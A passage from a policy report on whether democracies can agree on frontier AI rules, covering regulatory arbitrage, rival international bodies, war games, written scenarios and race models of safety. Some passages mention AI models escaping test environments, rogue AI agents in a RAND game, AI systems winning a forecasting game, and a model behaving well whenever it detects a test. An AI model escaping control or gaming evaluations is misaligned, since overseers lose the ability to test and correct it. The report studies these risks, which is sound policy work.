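The evidence for the second route is also mixed. South Korea's law, like the EU's, puts heavier duties on riskier uses of AI, and Brazil's Senate passed a similar bill in December 2024. But the most widely copied number in frontier regulation is probably the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations set by President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order has since been rescinded, but the same figure appears in the laws of California, New York and South Korea. So far, the spread of frontier-model rules from California to other American states is better documented than any spread from the EU.

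Regulatory arbitrage, which means moving or staging an activity where the rules are laxest, works in the opposite direction. There is no well-documented case of a company moving a frontier training run to another country to escape safety rules. This is weak evidence that it will not happen, because American companies already do most of their training in the United States, where no federal safety law applies, and so have had little reason to move. Companies that did move would also have no reason to say why, and could truthfully cite cheaper electricity or faster building permits.

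A copyright case shows how arbitrage could work. Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that part of its claim in 2025 because it could not show that the training had happened in the United Kingdom. British copyright law therefore did not reach the training of a model that people could use in Britain, although Stability may not have chosen the location to avoid that law. A safety law that applied only to training within a country's borders would have the same weakness.

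Developers that dislike a state's law can lobby Congress to override it, which is cheaper than moving. The June draft would have overridden such laws for three years. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode state laws. So far, the fight over US state laws is a clearer example of companies seeking lighter rules than anything they have done between countries.

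### The organisation in Shanghai and the UN dialogue

China has set up an international AI institution, while the democracies have mostly signed declarations. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai that China had proposed only a year earlier. The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*).

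Brazil is clearly a democracy. Freedom House rates it Free, and V-Dem's 2025 report classes it as an electoral democracy, one step below liberal democracy, because it has free and fair elections but weaker limits on the executive. None of the other five is a democracy by V-Dem's measure. Brazil had shown interest in the Council of Europe's AI convention, but the delay to that treaty has kept it outside, while China offered it a founding seat in another body.

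The Shanghai agreement has more signatories than the Council of Europe's convention, but the two are hard to compare because the agreement creates an organisation, while the convention sets duties for governments. China describes the new body's purpose as cooperation and global governance, and Stan reports no obligations for developers. Tanner and colleagues write that Chinese officials present the body as a platform for innovation. Its main attraction may be help with computing, training and technology, which poorer countries want more urgently than frontier safety rules.

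Before the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The dialogue is open to all 193 UN member states, but the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The United States sent working-level officials, and its representative spoke mainly about AI adoption and growth, while the EU warned against a race to the bottom.

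A UN scientific panel of 40 experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, informs the dialogue. Its first report found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling every four to seven months while reliable methods of control lagged behind. The panel makes no policy recommendations because its chairs think these would politicise its evidence. Governments can therefore agree on the danger and do nothing about it, but the United States and China can also both accept the findings without having to accept a particular treaty.

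Neither body has tried to write binding limits for frontier models, so they compete with a safety treaty among democracies more for members than over rules. A treaty that needed India, Brazil, Kenya or Indonesia would have to offer them something they could not get more easily from the Shanghai body, or from the United States through Pax Silica.

### Technical standards and trade agreements

Engineers have agreed on more shared rules than diplomats have. In December 2023, a joint committee of the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published a standard for how an organisation should manage AI, including responsibilities, risk assessment and internal audits. Companies can hire an auditor to certify that they meet it. National standards bodies from China, the United States and Europe sit on the committee. The standard is voluntary and contains little about what a frontier model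 must not be able to do.

A standard can gain legal force when a law refers to it. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an official European standard for high-risk systems gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume it complies unless they have evidence that it does not. European standards committees will therefore write many of the EU's actual requirements, which is why their slow progress delayed the law by 16 months. A treaty could use standards in the same way and update them without being ratified again, but it would also depend on the committees.

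At a UN agency's AI summit in July, a Chinese government research institute also launched an initiative that invites organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing models. The allied network of government testing institutes works on much the same problem. If the two groups adopted incompatible tests, a later agreement that included China would be harder to verify.

Some governments hope to put AI rules into trade agreements, under which a country that breaks a rule can lose access to a market. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is preparing a Digital Economy Framework Agreement that is to have the force of a treaty and include terms on AI, according to 虎嗅网's adaptation of a Lowy Institute article. The article cites the digital agreement between Singapore and Australia as a model, and argues that small groups with similar views act faster than global ones. ASEAN's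 members range from democracies such as the Philippines to one-party states such as Vietnam, so the similarity must be in their trading interests. Three members, Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, have already blocked Grok, xAI's chatbot, because people used it to make deepfakes.

The binding rules in digital trade agreements have so far mainly covered subjects other than AI. The Singapore–Australia agreement has firm rules on cross-border data flows but treats AI as an area for cooperation. In their 2020 agreement, Singapore, Chile and New Zealand state only that they "shall endeavour" to promote ethical frameworks for AI. None of these provisions yet requires a developer to test a model.

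Some binding trade rules could get in the way of a safety treaty. The United States' agreement with Mexico and Canada generally bars each government from demanding a company's source code, or the algorithms in it, as a condition of selling software in its country. There is an exception for regulators conducting a specific investigation or inspection. Canada could use this exception to examine a model it suspected was dangerous, but would have more trouble justifying a standing demand for every developer's training code, which MIRI's draft treaty requires.

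## Scenarios, war games and forecasts of a failure to agree

National rules for frontier models are too recent for their long-term effects to be clear, so some researchers use scenarios and war games to explore what might happen. A scenario is a written story about a possible future. In a war game, or tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies and react to a fictional crisis. None of the exercises below ran the same story with and without a treaty, so they are more useful for understanding how cooperation breaks down than for estimating how much a treaty would help.

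### Games about governments in a crisis

The older evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about an AI race between the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Facilitators ran 43 games over about four years. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them hold, and the better outcomes usually required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete. The game is less useful for studying relations between allies, because its two main governments are rivals.

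RAND, an American research organisation, has since run a larger series of games about artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Girven, who works on the series, counts 52 sessions on nine crisis scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND began running in spring 2025. The players, who were current and former US officials and policy analysts, acted as the president's senior security advisers for two hours.

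In the first turn of the game, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world. All four groups of players said they would need international cooperation, including with China, but that it would be hard to arrange in time. They wanted diplomatic plans and a private channel to Beijing ready beforehand.

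The players' response also depended on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's immediate help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. An agreement to share evidence after an incident could therefore matter a good deal, even if it didn't limit anyone's models.

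*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions of Two Moonshots, a scenario in which players advise the American president. The players learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claims to have reached it already and wants government support. Players who worried most about falling behind wanted to speed up American AI or slow China's, while those who worried more about safety would have given up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. This disagreement among people given the same briefing suggests that whether Washington seeks limits at all could depend on who is advising the president.

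RAND's European branch ran a similar exercise with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the players' own government has backed and funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. Then a rival open-weight model comes out that is just as capable and has few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

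The officials found that they needed other countries' help but that negotiations were too slow for the crisis. They debated whether to share intelligence on the attacks with a few trusted allies or more widely, even with possible adversaries. They also could not judge the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account. Their priorities included agreed thresholds for declaring a crisis, independent testing, and international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. The Paris Call later promised shared evaluation but set no thresholds for declaring a crisis.

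In each of these RAND sessions, all the players worked for the same government. They could decide to cooperate with allies, but nobody played an ally who refused.

Two games in the format of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, varied which government led. In one, the American executive took the danger seriously and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the cautious and competent government, the other players behaved roughly as people expect them to, and the AI systems won easily. China had much less leverage than the United States. Each scenario was played only once, and the AI's goals depended partly on chance, but the contrast is discouraging for a coalition that hopes to lead without the United States.

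### Two written scenarios

*Europe 2031* (Juijn, Petropoulos and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed story about allies drifting apart. AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors wrote it, mostly in their free time, and published it in June. It is fiction, so unlike a war game it had no players and no repeated runs.

In the scenario, Washington pressures the Netherlands in 2028 to stop ASML from selling older chip-making machines to China. Other EU countries offer little support, and the Dutch give in and get nothing in return. A year later the United States runs short of computing power and sorts countries into tiers. It puts most of Europe in the second tier, where American cloud companies halve its allocation. The EU considers trade retaliation, but the vote falls short of a qualified majority. By 2031 the White House demands control of ASML itself, and Europe must become an American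 protectorate, side with China or be isolated.

Part of this seemed to come true almost immediately. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, points out that the US order blocking foreign access to Anthropic's Fable model came only two days after the story was published, though the story had placed such restrictions in 2029. In the story, access was rationed because computing power was scarce, whereas the actual order came from a security scare and applied to every foreign country alike.

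Schaefer also collected criticism. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, objected on safety grounds to copying America's huge data centres and models, and said the story overlooked successes such as the EU's code of practice. Giorgos Verdi of the Open Markets Institute Europe thought it unfair to portray EU officials as out of touch. A larger problem for this report is that a treaty might not have fixed the main causes of Europe's troubles in the story, which are too little computing power and too little unity.

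The second study is *The future of AI* by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. It contains five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ in whether AI research speeds itself up or levels off, and in whether one actor dominates or several compete. In one ending, a research group removes the safeguards from a powerful American open-weight model, and hackers use uncensored copies to attack shops, logistics firms and city governments. The major powers often ignore attacks that hit their rivals.

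The United States, the EU and China then hastily pass matching laws that ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. NATO enlarges its cyber centre, but the next AI summit draws mostly Western countries. Rules thus converge without a treaty, while wider diplomacy shrinks. In this scenario AI progress levels off by late 2026, which has not happened. The ending doesn't depend much on that premise, though, since progress picks up again before the attacks start.

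These studies, and what governments have signed so far, suggest four paths the democracies could take without a common treaty. A country could be on two of them at once.

### A supply bloc without safety rules

The United States could lead a bloc in which allies get American chips and models in return for following American export controls, with no shared rules on testing. An ally that depends on American models has a reason to accept Washington's terms rather than press for its own. Allies that negotiate separately have little to bargain with. *Europe 2031* puts Europe's share of the world's AI compute at 5 per cent and America's at 80 per cent.

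Signs of this path have already appeared. In July, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was deciding which allies could use the models most capable of cyber operations, and that the argument was confined to informal talks at the alliance's Ankara summit. By November, OpenAI had given NATO its most advanced cybersecurity AI. Tucker (2026) reports in *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* that NATO operators built and used AI agents in an exercise that month with the company's help. Allied access has widened since June, contrary to the trend in *Europe 2031*, but allies still have no right to it.

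A clearer sign would be a published American list that gave countries different levels of access to frontier models, on conditions that covered export controls but not safety testing. The bloc would have a formal structure if the Trump administration applied to models the three-group system it dropped for chips. A requirement that members test models to a common standard would suggest the opposite.

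### A middle-power treaty without the United States

The middle powers could instead write a treaty among themselves and use their position in the chip supply chain as leverage. *Europe 2031* recommends a similar plan, but with a coalition rather than a treaty. The Netherlands, Germany and France would work with countries such as Norway, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and South Korea. They could demand access to frontier AI or insist on safer models, and perhaps mediate between Washington and Beijing.

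But access and safety could easily conflict. If the Dutch, Japanese and South Koreans threatened to withhold chipmaking machines and memory chips, Washington might offer them guaranteed access to the best models. They would then have to choose between accepting this and holding out for testing rules, and each government would face pressure at home to accept. The Dutch episode in the story also shows that partners who praise a coalition may not share the burden when one member comes under pressure.

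Of the eight countries named in *Europe 2031*, all but South Korea signed the September call, the Paris Call or both. At least one of these governments, Canada's, has rehearsed AI crises. *AI National Security Scenarios*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, grew out of a full-day exercise that CIGI ran in spring 2025 with the Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet.

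A negotiating committee with a mandate and a deadline would be a sign that this path was under way, since the Council of Europe needed one before it could produce a text. A joint decision by the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments to attach safety conditions to their exports would be a stronger sign, because they would lose sales. Another declaration would be a weak sign.

### EU rules that spread through the market

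In a third scenario, the Brussels effect would partly substitute for a treaty. If developers met the EU's requirements everywhere, other governments could rely on the same tests without writing their own.

A developer will do this only while losing European customers would cost it more than complying. If computing power is so scarce that American companies can sell all of it at home, as happens in 2029 in *Europe 2031*, the EU's threat to close its market becomes much weaker. Regulators in the story also face a technical obstacle, because by 2028 AI systems no longer reason in language that people can read. Regulators' usual tools stop working just as the EU's AI Office is caught up in proceedings against two American developers. The Commission appears close to investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so such proceedings too may begin earlier than in the story.

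Those investigations could provide the early sign. If the AI Office's questions led OpenAI or Anthropic to change how it contains unreleased models in its American laboratories, EU rules would be directly affecting frontier development. It would also be significant if Canada or Japan accepted the AI Office's evaluation of a model instead of doing its own. If companies made separate European versions of more products, that would suggest they had found it cheaper to split the market.

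### Countries that choose between American and Chinese systems

Without common rules, other countries may have to choose between American and Chinese AI, often for reasons unrelated to safety. A ministry that builds its tax or health service on one supplier's models will come to depend on that supplier for updates and trained staff, so a choice made because of price or a cheap loan becomes expensive to reverse. The country can also adopt the supplier's standards by default, if its regulator learns to use only the tests that come with the system.

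*Europe 2031* leaves Europe caught between an America that leads in cognitive AI and a China that dominates physical AI, such as robots, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*. In the scenario, China offers credit lines across Europe in 2030, partly to draw it away from Washington. Poorer countries would probably face such offers sooner, since they have less money to build their own systems.

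Membership in the Shanghai organisation or Pax Silica is weak evidence that a government has taken a side, because it can join without giving up its other suppliers. A contract for chips, loans or cloud services that bars the customer from using the other side's systems would be much stronger evidence. So would a refusal by either power to sell to a country because of a body it had joined.

### Agreement after a serious incident

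Any of these paths could change suddenly if an AI system caused a disaster. People who expect a treaty to follow often have in mind nuclear precedents, which are mixed.

| Event | What governments agreed on | Time to agree on a text | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban missile crisis, October 1962 | Partial ban on nuclear tests | 9 months | Yes |
| Chernobyl accident, April 1986 | Conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and on emergency help | 5 months | Yes |
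| Fukushima accident, March 2011 | Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety | Nearly 4 years | No |
| Covid-19 pandemic, from early 2020 | Pandemic Agreement, with an annex on sharing pathogens left for later | More than 5 years | Yes, once in force |
| AI models escaping tests, summer 2026 | September call and Paris Call | 2 to 4 months | No |

The convention on reporting nuclear accidents entered into force only six months after Chernobyl. But it required little, mainly that a government warn others of an accident that could affect them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency had already issued guidelines in 1985. The test ban also came quickly because of earlier work, in talks that had been going on since 1958. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19, well above the two thirds needed. Negotiators left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and an AI treaty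 might likewise have to leave out whatever inspectors cannot find.

A severe shock is evidently not enough to make governments agree quickly to a binding remedy that is expensive or intrusive. After Fukushima, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment to the convention on nuclear safety, but the United States and other governments opposed it, and the parties settled for a declaration. The COVID-19 pandemic killed millions of people, yet governments took years to write an agreement and put off one of its hardest questions.

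The games give further reason for doubt. Robot Insurgency players who blamed China prepared for confrontation, so a disaster with an unclear cause could make agreement harder. In the European sessions, officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis. Outside the games, fear of a dangerous model led the United States to shut out its allies in June rather than form a common regime with them.

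A serious incident would therefore probably do most to advance a narrow treaty that governments had already drafted, such as one on reporting and emergency contacts. It would do less to advance a cap on computing power, because governments would still have to agree on the threshold and the inspections. The summer's escapes killed nobody, so they are weak evidence of what a deadly accident would do. An agreed text on incident reporting, ready to sign before the next emergency, would be an early sign that governments were preparing for such an accident.

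### Forecasts of a binding agreement

There is no published probability that liberal democracies will ratify a binding treaty on frontier models, because no forecasting-platform question or expert survey closely matches that question.

A loosely worded forecasting question could also mislead. If a platform asked whether a binding international AI treaty would be in force by the end of 2027, the Council of Europe's convention could make the answer "yes", although it sets no limits on frontier models. A more useful question would be whether the United States, or the states that host most of the world's AI compute, will have ratified a treaty that imposes a specific duty, such as testing before release.

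The evidence so far supports only rough judgements. The Council of Europe's convention has a good chance of entering into force by the end of 2027, but a treaty on frontier AI that includes the United States still looks unlikely before 2029.

### How far to trust games and scenarios

The games provide less evidence than the number of sessions suggests. Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places in the four Robot Insurgency groups, and current or former officials filled the other 17. One group of 12 included nine junior analysts and only one official. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises about AI-made viruses, with 119 participants in total. They were a broader range of people, but each exercise still had only about a dozen.

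The designers also determine much of the result. Robot Insurgency gives players one week between turns, and a treaty takes months at best, so it is unsurprising that players found diplomacy too slow. RAND's team chose to emphasise loss of control and adjusted the scenario between sessions. Players had to assume that American politics and foreign relations would stay much as they were in 2025, which rules out the kind of break between allies that a failure to agree might cause.

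Many players can guess the expected lesson. RAND invited people partly because they had worked on AI or shown interest in it, and someone who spends two hours on an AI disaster will naturally leave wanting better preparation for one. *Europe 2031* is openly meant to "shake the continent into action", and it doesn't say how likely its story is. The Centre for Future Generations uses five scenarios, including one of international cooperation, to look for policies that would work in all of them. Having five scenarios doesn't mean that each has a one-in-five chance.

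Agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because the same people wrote several of them. Juijn co-wrote both *Europe 2031* and *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a call for European preparedness that RAND Europe published with the Centre for Future Generations. Shamir also worked on that report, and later on the European exercises. The United States and China ban open frontier models in both *Europe 2031* and the think tank's cyberattack ending, but this similarity may reflect shared assumptions more than independent reasoning.

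*AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026 by Britain's Government Office for Science, combines six major uncertainties into five futures and leaves out any policy response so that officials can test their own ideas against each future. This makes it a suitable starting point for comparing outcomes with and without a treaty, which the other exercises do not do. A team could play each future twice, once with a treaty and once without, and assign Washington, Brussels, Tokyo and Ottawa to separate groups that were free to refuse one another.

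## Whether divided rules raise or lower the risk of catastrophe

Much of the argument that divided rules raise the risk of catastrophe rests on mathematical models of AI races. These models calculate how much caution competing developers will choose when nobody imposes it, so they come closer than war games to comparing a world with common rules to one without them. The opposing argument draws mostly on the history of international institutions, in which a single body has sometimes done worse than several.

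### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.8 scores 0.1, so it loses to a weaker team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.3.

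The winner's safety level alone then determines the outcome for everyone, whatever precautions the losers took. At a level of 0.2, the AI has a 20 per cent chance of working as intended and an 80 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

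Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If all n teams choose the same safety level s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so this raises the team's expected payoff by εse/µ. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), where the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ/(en) is above 1, they choose full safety.

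When µ and enmity (e) both equal 1, two teams run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five teams run an 80 per cent risk. If enmity falls to 0.5, two teams take full precautions and the risk disappears, while five teams still run a 60 per cent risk.

Information makes things worse. The table applies the paper's formulas with enmity at 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
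|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows its capability is low has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

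Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and capability affects who wins much more than cutting corners does. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team rarely beats four others.

The model includes the number of developers but not the number of sets of rules. A treaty would take away developers' choice of safety level without reducing their number. If every team had to take full precautions and did so, the most capable team would still win and no team would cause a disaster. In this model, divided rules are dangerous to the extent that they leave some developers free to choose their own safety level.

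Enmity probably also differs between companies and governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. That corresponds to an enmity, e, close to 1.

### What newer models confirm and revise

The assumption that caution slows companies down has some support. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less careful competitors. *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the result as a collective trap, in which every company spends less on safety than it would like, yet none gains an advantage over the others.

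Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models companies that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers. Each company bears only part of the danger its speed creates but keeps the whole advantage of arriving early. Gan sets the model so that three racing companies run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. The risk is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four or five. A shared rule on how much computing power companies may put into research cuts the risk to 6 per cent, but lengthens the most dangerous stretch of development from 18 months to 69.

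These percentages depend on the assumed starting point. If three racing companies run a risk of 25 per cent instead, the common rule cuts it to about 4 per cent. The rule lowers the risk from either starting point, but the kind of rule matters. When Gan makes every company raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent but doesn't limit speed, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, because the companies respond by racing harder. A treaty that required tests but didn't limit speed might lose some of its benefit in the same way.

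*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change speed at any time and react to each other. In the model, safety research advances steadily, and danger arises only when the more capable company gets ahead of it. Suppose that both companies' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced, but by 10 per cent if they kept level with safety research, which advances at half their top speed. Both would then do better to hold back together if racing carried a risk of disaster above roughly 10 per cent a year.

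Each company might still want to go ahead alone, so the outcome depends on the size of the risk. The companies race when the risk is low, but when it is high, racing is no longer stable and they hold back without being told to. In between, either outcome can sustain itself, and what each company expects the other to do determines which one occurs. A treaty could have a large effect with modest penalties in this middle range, since it would mainly need to convince each side that the other would hold back.

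Fudenberg and Koh also revise the earlier finding on information. If companies can hide new capabilities for a time, restraint becomes harder to sustain, because a company that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. The results differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety level once and cannot react afterwards. Parties to a treaty would watch each other for years, so the newer result fits them better. It supports sharing test results, which the Paris signatories have promised to do.

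### The argument from the laxest jurisdiction

A catastrophe would cross borders, so strict rules in one country protect its people only if developers elsewhere are careful too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten countries each host one frontier developer. Nine are strict, and their developers each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The tenth is lax, and its developer has a 5 per cent chance. The total risk is 5.9 per cent a year. If the nine strict countries eliminated their risk, the total would still be 5 per cent.

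Restraint by some developers may also do little to slow the rest. When one of Gan's three companies cuts its research to the level set by the common rule, the other two slow down only slightly. The risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent, about a quarter of the reduction achieved when the rule binds all three. If the prize for winning were smaller, the other two might even speed up.

The argument holds only if the lax country can produce a dangerous model. A gap between Norwegian and Canadian rules matters little for training, because neither country hosts much of the world's computing power. The United States and China matter most. But misuse is also possible in countries with little computing power, because criminals can run a stolen or openly published model with far fewer chips than it took to train.

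Weak common rules can raise the risk of catastrophe. If all ten countries in the example adopted a compromise that left each developer with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the total risk would rise from 5.9 to 9.6 per cent, because the added risk from the nine strict countries would outweigh the reduction in the lax one. The compromise would reduce the total only if it brought every developer's risk below about 0.6 per cent. Negotiators could avoid the problem by setting a minimum standard that members are free to exceed, as the Council of Europe's convention does for private companies. But a country that exceeds the minimum puts its own companies at a disadvantage, so the minimum may become the norm.

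### Why several regimes might be safer than one

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared the records of single international bodies and overlapping ones. They wrote before frontier models became a political issue, and about AI policy in general, so their evidence comes from trade, the environment and other fields.

Some of the evidence favours a single body. Separate regimes can work against each other, as when the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of chemicals that spared the ozone layer but were powerful greenhouse gases. Poorer governments and campaign groups struggle to send people to every regime's meetings. A strong central body also has influence outside its own field. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking the World Trade Organization's rules.

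But big institutions are slow to build. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 per cent. The trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a cut of 38 per cent. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have much more at stake than others and companies know more than governments.

A central body may also be brittle. Companies that want to influence it have only one place to lobby, and critics accused the World Health Organization of giving in to corporate influence during the 2009 flu pandemic. Having several bodies is an imperfect defence, because a rich company can lobby all of them while its critics cannot. If a flagship AI institution failed in public, governments might also be reluctant to try a better one. The paper warns that locking in a badly designed body could be "a fate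 worse than fragmentation".

Several regimes can also cover each other's mistakes. The EU's code might catch an escape from a test environment that New York's narrower definition of a reportable incident would probably miss. If both had adopted New York's definition, neither regulator would hear about it. As experiments, different rules are useful only if governments compare results and copy what works, and if a failed experiment is survivable. Lessons from a catastrophe come too late to prevent it, so regulators have to learn from smaller failures, such as a model that escapes and does little damage.

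In *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, Komaitis (2026) applies the case for several bodies to the September call, which he says leaders of more than 30 countries had signed by October. He calls its demand for testing and independent evaluation essential but doubts the need for a new central institution. His model is the internet, where one organisation develops technical standards, another coordinates domain names and regional registries manage network addresses. After a self-spreading program disrupted much of the internet in 1988, countries and companies set up their own emergency teams. In 1990 these teams formed a network to exchange information instead of putting a single authority in charge.

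Komaitis wants AI evaluation institutes to develop in the same way, with researchers in Nairobi noticing problems with language or public services that those in Silicon Valley would miss. The institutes' results would have to be comparable, so he also wants common standards, accreditation and controlled access to models. In this report's terms, he supports a common regime but opposes a central body to oversee it.

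The internet comparison is weakest on prevention, because emergency teams can share a repair after an attack but cannot stop a company from releasing a dangerous product. Komaitis himself points out that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. That makes independent expertise more valuable, but it also means a few governments could stop most dangerous training if they agreed to.

The case for fully accepting divided rules is strongest for ordinary uses of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* is about adoption in places such as banks, laboratories and city governments, where a bad local rule does mostly local damage. Even there, participants in a policy dialogue described in *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) thought fragmentation could cause problems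 unless governments mapped and coordinated their rules.

### Three reviewers and two ways to connect them

Whether several regimes are safer than one depends heavily on what happens when they disagree. As an illustration, suppose that three countries each review a dangerous model, and that each reviewer misses the danger 10 per cent of the time.

If the developer needs all three approvals, the model gets through only when all three reviewers miss the danger. If their mistakes are independent, the probability of that is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. If any one approval is enough, the model gets through unless all three reviewers catch the danger, and the probability is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 27.1 per cent. A single reviewer would miss the danger 10 per cent of the time, so requiring all three approvals cuts the risk to a hundredth of that, while requiring any one of the three nearly triples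 it.

Real reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Reviewers may use the same tests, rely on the same information from the developer, or face a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test. Suppose all three reviewers miss the same 5 per cent of dangerous models, and each independently misses about 5.3 per cent of the rest. Each reviewer's overall miss rate is still 10 per cent.

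| Approvals needed | Independent mistakes | Half of each reviewer's mistakes shared | All mistakes shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| Any one | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |

Shared mistakes remove most of the benefit of requiring three approvals. In the middle column, the strict rule lets through 50 times as many dangerous models as when mistakes are independent. Where any one approval is enough, shared mistakes help, because the developer has less to gain from trying a second reviewer.

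Members of a common regime therefore need to agree on what follows from an evaluator's findings more than they need to use identical tests. They could agree to halt a release everywhere if one reviewer raises a serious objection, while British, French and Japanese evaluators keep using different methods. This is compatible with Komaitis's proposal, as long as the demand for comparable results does not become a requirement to use a single set of tests.

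Mutual recognition could do harm if governments designed it carelessly. If every member accepts any other member's approval, a developer needs only one approval, and the miss rate is 27.1 per cent. If members recognise each other's refusals instead, the miss rate is 0.1 per cent. But the second arrangement would also block more safe models, since reviewers who each wrongly reject 10 per cent of them would together block 27.1 per cent. Companies would press governments to weaken such a rule, and a member could abuse it to hold back a foreign competitor.

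For catastrophic risk, the world today is closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top one. The EU can keep a model out of the European market, but it cannot stop an American company from using the model in the United States, where no federal approval is needed. Separate approvals work well enough for medicines because a bad drug mostly harms patients in the countries that allowed it. An AI system that escaped its developer's control could also harm people in countries that had not approved it, and it might escape before anyone had applied for approval.

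### Whether a treaty among democracies would help China catch up

A treaty that slowed only democracies might raise the risk by leaving the frontier to a less careful rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the American Enterprise Institute's warning that an American moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". If the second-placed country takes fewer precautions, the world becomes more dangerous as that country catches up, regardless of who would use AI better. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a shrinking lead also makes the leader less careful.

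The objection is weak against a treaty that excludes the United States, because such a treaty could hardly slow the leading developers. It does apply to a treaty that includes the United States but not China.

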